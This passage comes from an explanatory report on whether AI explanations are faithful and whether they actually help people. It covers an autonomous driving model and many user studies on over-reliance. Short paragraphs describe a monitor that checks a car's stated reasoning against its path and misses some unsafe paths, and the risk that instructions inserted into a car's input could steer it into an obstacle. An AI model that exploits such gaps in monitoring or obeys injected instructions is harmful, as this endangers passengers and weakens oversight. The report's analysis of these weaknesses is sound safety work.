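A passenger cannot correct the car's path, so she mainly wants to know that it has noticed a hazard such as a pedestrian. The car's explanation therefore has to describe the scene accurately, though it could also persuade her to trust a bad plan. The car would also have to show her only some of its explanations, because a model like Alpamayo can produce a new one about ten times a second. Nguyen and colleagues also saw Alpamayo's decisions switch between left and right from one step to the next.

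A remote assistant, who helps a stuck car from a control room, could gain more from the car's stated reasons. Alpamayo 1.5 failed all four attempts to finish one simulated suburban road, and its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that were not there. An assistant could have spotted the mistake by looking at the camera feed. When the researchers inserted a sentence telling the car to accelerate, it finished the road every time. But an assistant who could insert such instructions could also send the car into an obstacle she had not seen, so the car would need a separate safety check before acting on them.

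The sentence may have played no part in the car's decision, unlike the object labels recorded before the Uber crash, so an investigator should look elsewhere for the cause. To replay the final seconds with a model like Alpamayo, the investigator would need the inputs, the exact model version and the random numbers the action expert started from. The investigator could then change the sentence or erase an object and see whether the car would have braked.

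A certifier could accept a monitor that raises an alarm when the sentence and the path disagree, and judge it by its error rates. Yu and colleagues' best version scored between 0.65 and 0.82 on a scale where 1 means no missed mismatches and no false alarms. Even a perfect monitor would have missed two of the nine unsafe paths in their main set, because those paths matched their sentences. The monitor also depends on the sentence being reliable. In the study, people removed the unreliable third of the sentences by hand, which isn't possible while a car is driving.

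If the developer also wants to cite the sentences as the car's reasons, the certifier should ask for tests like those at the invented crossing. The developer would rerun several thousand scenes with the decision reversed, the named object erased and the recent motion changed, and report how often the path responds as the sentence implies. Each new version would need the same tests. Manalu's and Nguyen's teams tested Alpamayo R1 and 1.5, which behaved very differently from each other, so the results are a poor guide to Alpamayo 2 Super or the smaller model meant for the car.

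## What user studies show about explanations and decisions

An engineer can test whether a driving model's one-sentence explanation is faithful by changing the sentence and rerunning the scene. Finding out whether people who read it understand the car better, or take over at the right moments, requires an experiment with people, and most research on explanation methods doesn't include one.

### How rarely researchers ask people

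*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest estimate of the share of papers that test their methods on people, at 0.7%. The team searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers, for words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user test" or "end-user feedback". The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method on people.

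The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search terms include "user experiment" and "user trial" but not "user study", the usual term in the field. A paper whose abstract mentions "a user study with 40 pilots" could therefore be among the 18,254 but not the 253. The total also includes papers by scientists who used an explanation method to study their own data and had no outside users to test. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would only raise the figure to 7%.

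Counts that go beyond searching abstracts are higher. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences, and one in five tested their method with users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used an AI model to answer questions about each paper, and its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks. A share between a tenth and a fifth is therefore more plausible for the main conferences, but that is still low for research meant to help people understand.

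Many of the studies that do involve people are weak. Thirteen of Suh's 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies. They report that most are hard to reproduce, don't discuss their limitations, and use participants and tasks unlike those in real applications. Most also lack a proper comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation.

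A placebo explanation, such as "The ship is turning because the system selected a turn", has the form of a reason but carries no information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation satisfies people more than none, unless it is obviously false. If that is right, a researcher who compares an explanation with no explanation can't tell whether its content made any difference.

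### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest sets of experiments, with 3,800 participants, and one of the most awkward for the field. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some could see how the model worked, while others saw only its predictions. The number of inputs also varied.

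People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which reading how the model weighs details such as bathrooms leaves people less attention for what is unusual about an apartment.

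In this study, the same participants understood the model better but made worse decisions. The model was simpler than anything that steers a ship, and its workings were shown accurately, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the result. This is a reason to be cautious about the findings on van de Merwe's navigators, who understood more when the display showed more but did not have to catch an error.

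The more recent *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how accurate the explanation was. The experiment showed 200 people wavy curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve had either an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B), hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heat map marked the part of the curve that had decided the class, but didn't show whether it was a peak or a valley.

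The participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answer for 20 more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For some groups, the researchers had shifted the heat map sideways, so that only part of it covered the right place.

| Share of the heat map in the right place | Average score | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
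| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

A map that was 70% right was hardly more useful than one that was 55% right, and nobody in either group scored above 75%. The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance. If the same holds for other kinds of explanation, raising a method's faithfulness score from 55% to 70% may not help the people who read its explanations.

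Even the perfect map helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw it, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Of those 23, 11 could not state the rule or stated a wrong one. They may have learned a trick that worked, or understood the pattern without being able to describe it. A certifier who wants to know whether operators understand a system should therefore ask them both to predict its behaviour and to explain it.

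Baer and colleagues had to give up realism for this much control. There was no real AI behind the curves, and the participants were paid online volunteers with no stake in the outcome. Every group saw some kind of map, so the experiment can't show whether a poor map is worse than none. The researchers also deliberately used meaningless curves so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, whereas a navigator could draw on knowledge of ships.

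### The feeling of having understood

People often believe they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for causal mechanisms than for plain facts, partly because people who can name a thing's parts tend to assume they know how the parts work together.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read SHAP values. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests. A model made of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default, and shading in the table showed how much each fact about the borrower had contributed to the prediction. The team watched 40 people do the task and then repeated it with 107 online workers. Participants rated their understanding of the model lower after the researchers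 had tested that understanding.

Shapley values can lead users to overestimate how well they understand a model, because the values don't show how the inputs interact. A lender who has seen that a bad credit history raised the predicted risk in five cases may think she knows how the model treats credit history, but its effect depends on the borrower's other details.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes people who looked for information missing from the explanations and often made up plausible assumptions instead. An operator who reads "Giving way to vessel on starboard side" might similarly assume that the system has checked the water it is turning into.

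Knowledge of AI does little to stop people from trusting explanations too much. Chromik and colleagues cite earlier work in which even data scientists took such visual explanations at face value and missed problems in the data. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a study in which people with and without an AI background both trusted explanations too much when they contained numbers. A two-day course like the one ship A's owner offers its operators would need to include examples of wrong explanations.

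In Baer's experiment, 37% of the people with the worst heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect maps. Yet the group with the worst maps scored barely above chance. People's ratings of the explanation correlated with their scores only in the group with perfect maps, and mainly among those who predicted well. Self-ratings were therefore least informative about the people who most needed help. This also limits what we can conclude from the Antwerp seafarers' reports that the assistant's output was easy to understand.

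### Whether explanations improve decisions

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether people and an AI decide better together than either does alone, using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. The AI's advice improved the joint results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Baer and colleagues cite several studies with this pattern, but also some in which explanations reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong advice).

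*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 experiments from 27 articles to find the average effect. In each experiment, separate groups of people made choices with different kinds of help, and each choice was either right or wrong. Haag excluded 82 other reports because they had no suitable control group. The results are standardised mean differences, where 1 means two groups' averages are one standard deviation apart.

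| Comparison | Participants | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Nearly all the benefit of explained advice comes from the advice itself. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that a person with advice and explanations would outscore a person without help about 64% of the time. A difference of 0.09 means that a person with both would outscore a person with advice alone between 52% and 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

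Even the average of 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded each experiment for flaws such as unclear random assignment or dropping participants afterwards. Explanations appeared to add 0.28 in the experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

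Explanations helped in some experiments, but the type of explanation doesn't seem to account for the benefit. Showing each input's share of the credit added 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag suspects that the benefit depends on how well the explanation fits the task, and cites a medical-imaging experiment in which people worked better, and with less effort, when the explanation gave the reasons for the AI's answer than when it gave them more to absorb. In an investment task, the same kind of explanation changed which information people paid attention to and sometimes made their decisions worse.

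In Haag's figures, five of the 68 comparisons account for most of the variation between results. Without them, the average is 0.10 and the remaining comparisons differ little more than they would by chance. Explanations seem to have added about the same small amount in most of these experiments, so although fit is a plausible idea, there is less variation for it to explain than one might expect.

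User studies of explanations seldom involve professionals. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts reviewed cases with the help of a model. Three popular explanation methods, including SHAP, did not improve their decisions. In a second project, people had to match scientific papers with suitable reviewers, and highlights designed for that task helped them by marking the relevant passages in the documents.

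The two projects differ in many ways, so comparing them can't settle the matter, but one difference seems important. A reader can read a highlighted passage and judge it for herself, while an analyst shown a share of 0.3 for transaction size has only a description of the model and nothing to compare it with.

### More correct decisions and twice as many accepted errors

Haag's measure is the share of correct decisions, which can rise while a system becomes more dangerous. Suppose an aid advises ship A's operator either to turn or to hold course in 100 encounters, and is right in 80. Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision. Without explanations, the operator accepts 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so she makes 68 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so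 she makes 76 correct decisions but follows wrong advice 16 times instead of 8.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 76 |

With explanations, the operator's correct decisions rise from 68 to 76, but she also accepts 16 pieces of wrong advice instead of 8. She has become worse at telling good advice from bad. The gap between her acceptance rates for the two has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 10. When she accepts advice, it is right 82% of the time, barely better than the 80% she would get by accepting everything. A researcher who counted only correct decisions would miss this and report that the explanations worked.

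Which column is safer depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let c be the harm from accepting wrong advice, measured in units of the harm from rejecting right advice. The total harm is 24 + 8c without explanations and 8 + 16c with them. The explanations do more harm than good whenever

8 + 16c > 24 + 8c, which means c > 2.

In open water, rejecting right advice might waste a few minutes and some fuel, while accepting wrong advice might cause a collision. In that case c is far above 2, and the owner should switch the explanations off or change them. If rejecting right advice is also dangerous, c may be below 2, which would make the explanations worth having. A certifier can do this calculation only if the trial reports all four outcomes. A trial with only right advice, as in the Antwerp survey, would have shown only that acceptance rose from 70% to 90%.

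Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use data, objects to this kind of scoring in a 2023 blog post. If a person correctly judges that the AI is more likely to be right than she is and accepts advice that turns out to be wrong, most researchers would record this as over-reliance, even though she made the best decision she could. An operator who would get only 60 of the 100 encounters right alone, and who cannot spot the aid's errors, should accept all of its advice, and the 20 wrong outcomes would not be faults in her judgement.

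This objection matters for deciding what to fix. If the aid misses a wooden boat that is plainly visible on the camera feed, the operator could have caught the error, and a better display or training might help. If the boat appears on no screen, neither will help, and the owner needs a better detector. The certifier has to count the missed boat in both cases, because an operator's check doesn't protect against errors the operator cannot catch.

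### Deciding first and checking the advice

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such designs cognitive forcing. They tested designs in which people had to make their own decision first and could then revise it, wait for the advice, or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply displaying an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An owner who chooses displays by operator preference may therefore choose one that does less to reduce over-reliance.

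For ship A's operator, deciding first takes time, which matters little when a collision is 20 minutes away but a lot when it is two minutes away. The method also requires the system to wait for a person. If the ship turns by itself and the operator only supervises, she has no decision to make first. The display could instead prompt her now and then to predict the ship's next move, which would keep her attention on the traffic and give the owner a record of whether she understands the system. Nobody in these studies tested that version with navigators.

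Another remedy is to give explanations that make the advice easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it. They had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check, but explanations that saved little effort helped little.

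A maze is an ideal case, because anyone can trace the proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. Some advice at sea is almost as easy to check. If the system says "Turning to starboard for the vessel five miles off the starboard bow", the operator can use the radar to confirm that the vessel is there and on a steady bearing. In the earlier diversion example, the pilot could radio the tower about a wind report that was 50 minutes old. But people can check only what the explanation mentions. "No vessel detected within six miles" includes nothing specific to look up, so the operator has to search the whole camera picture to test it.

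*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also cites experiments with partial explanations and with contrastive ones, which anticipate a person's likely misconception. The contrastive explanations improved people's own decision-making skills, which would address the fear of some Antwerp respondents that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. Incorrect explanations can weaken people's skills. Baer and colleagues describe a study in which people classified buildings by style with an AI's help, and those who had read incorrect explanations did worse at the task when they later worked alone.

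### Foundations before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the trouble starts earlier, with how researchers choose their problems. In their survey of conference papers, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. They ask researchers to prioritize definitions, the properties an explanation must have, ways to evaluate it, and ways to act on it.

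They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 53% had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter either had not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. About 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, yet three quarters considered the methods at least moderately helpful. These respondents may be right, since many used the methods for exploring data or finding bugs. But people who found the methods useful were probably more likely to answer, and for the reasons Chromik's participants discovered, feeling helped is poor evidence that a method helps.

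Their checklist for new papers has five points: a clear definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a specific use, and an evaluation in the intended setting with its users. The claim that an explanation "helps trust" would fail this checklist, but it would pass if the claim were that remote operators who see the reasoning layer reject more wrong give-way decisions within three minutes than operators who don't. A certifier could use that result.

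Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that deep learning could advance through trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it, because benchmarks let everyone see which methods worked. They say explanation research has no comparable signal. Haag's results support this. Across dozens of experiments, three kinds of explanation produced an average gain close to zero, and none was clearly better than the others.

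The checklist is untested, and stricter papers alone will not make an operator look at the camera, but the checklist would at least change which methods reach her. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose using automatic scores for explanations only after an experiment has shown that higher scores go with better human performance on a particular task. For ship A, that means running the trial with operators and wrong advice before letting the developer tune the explanations against a faithfulness score.
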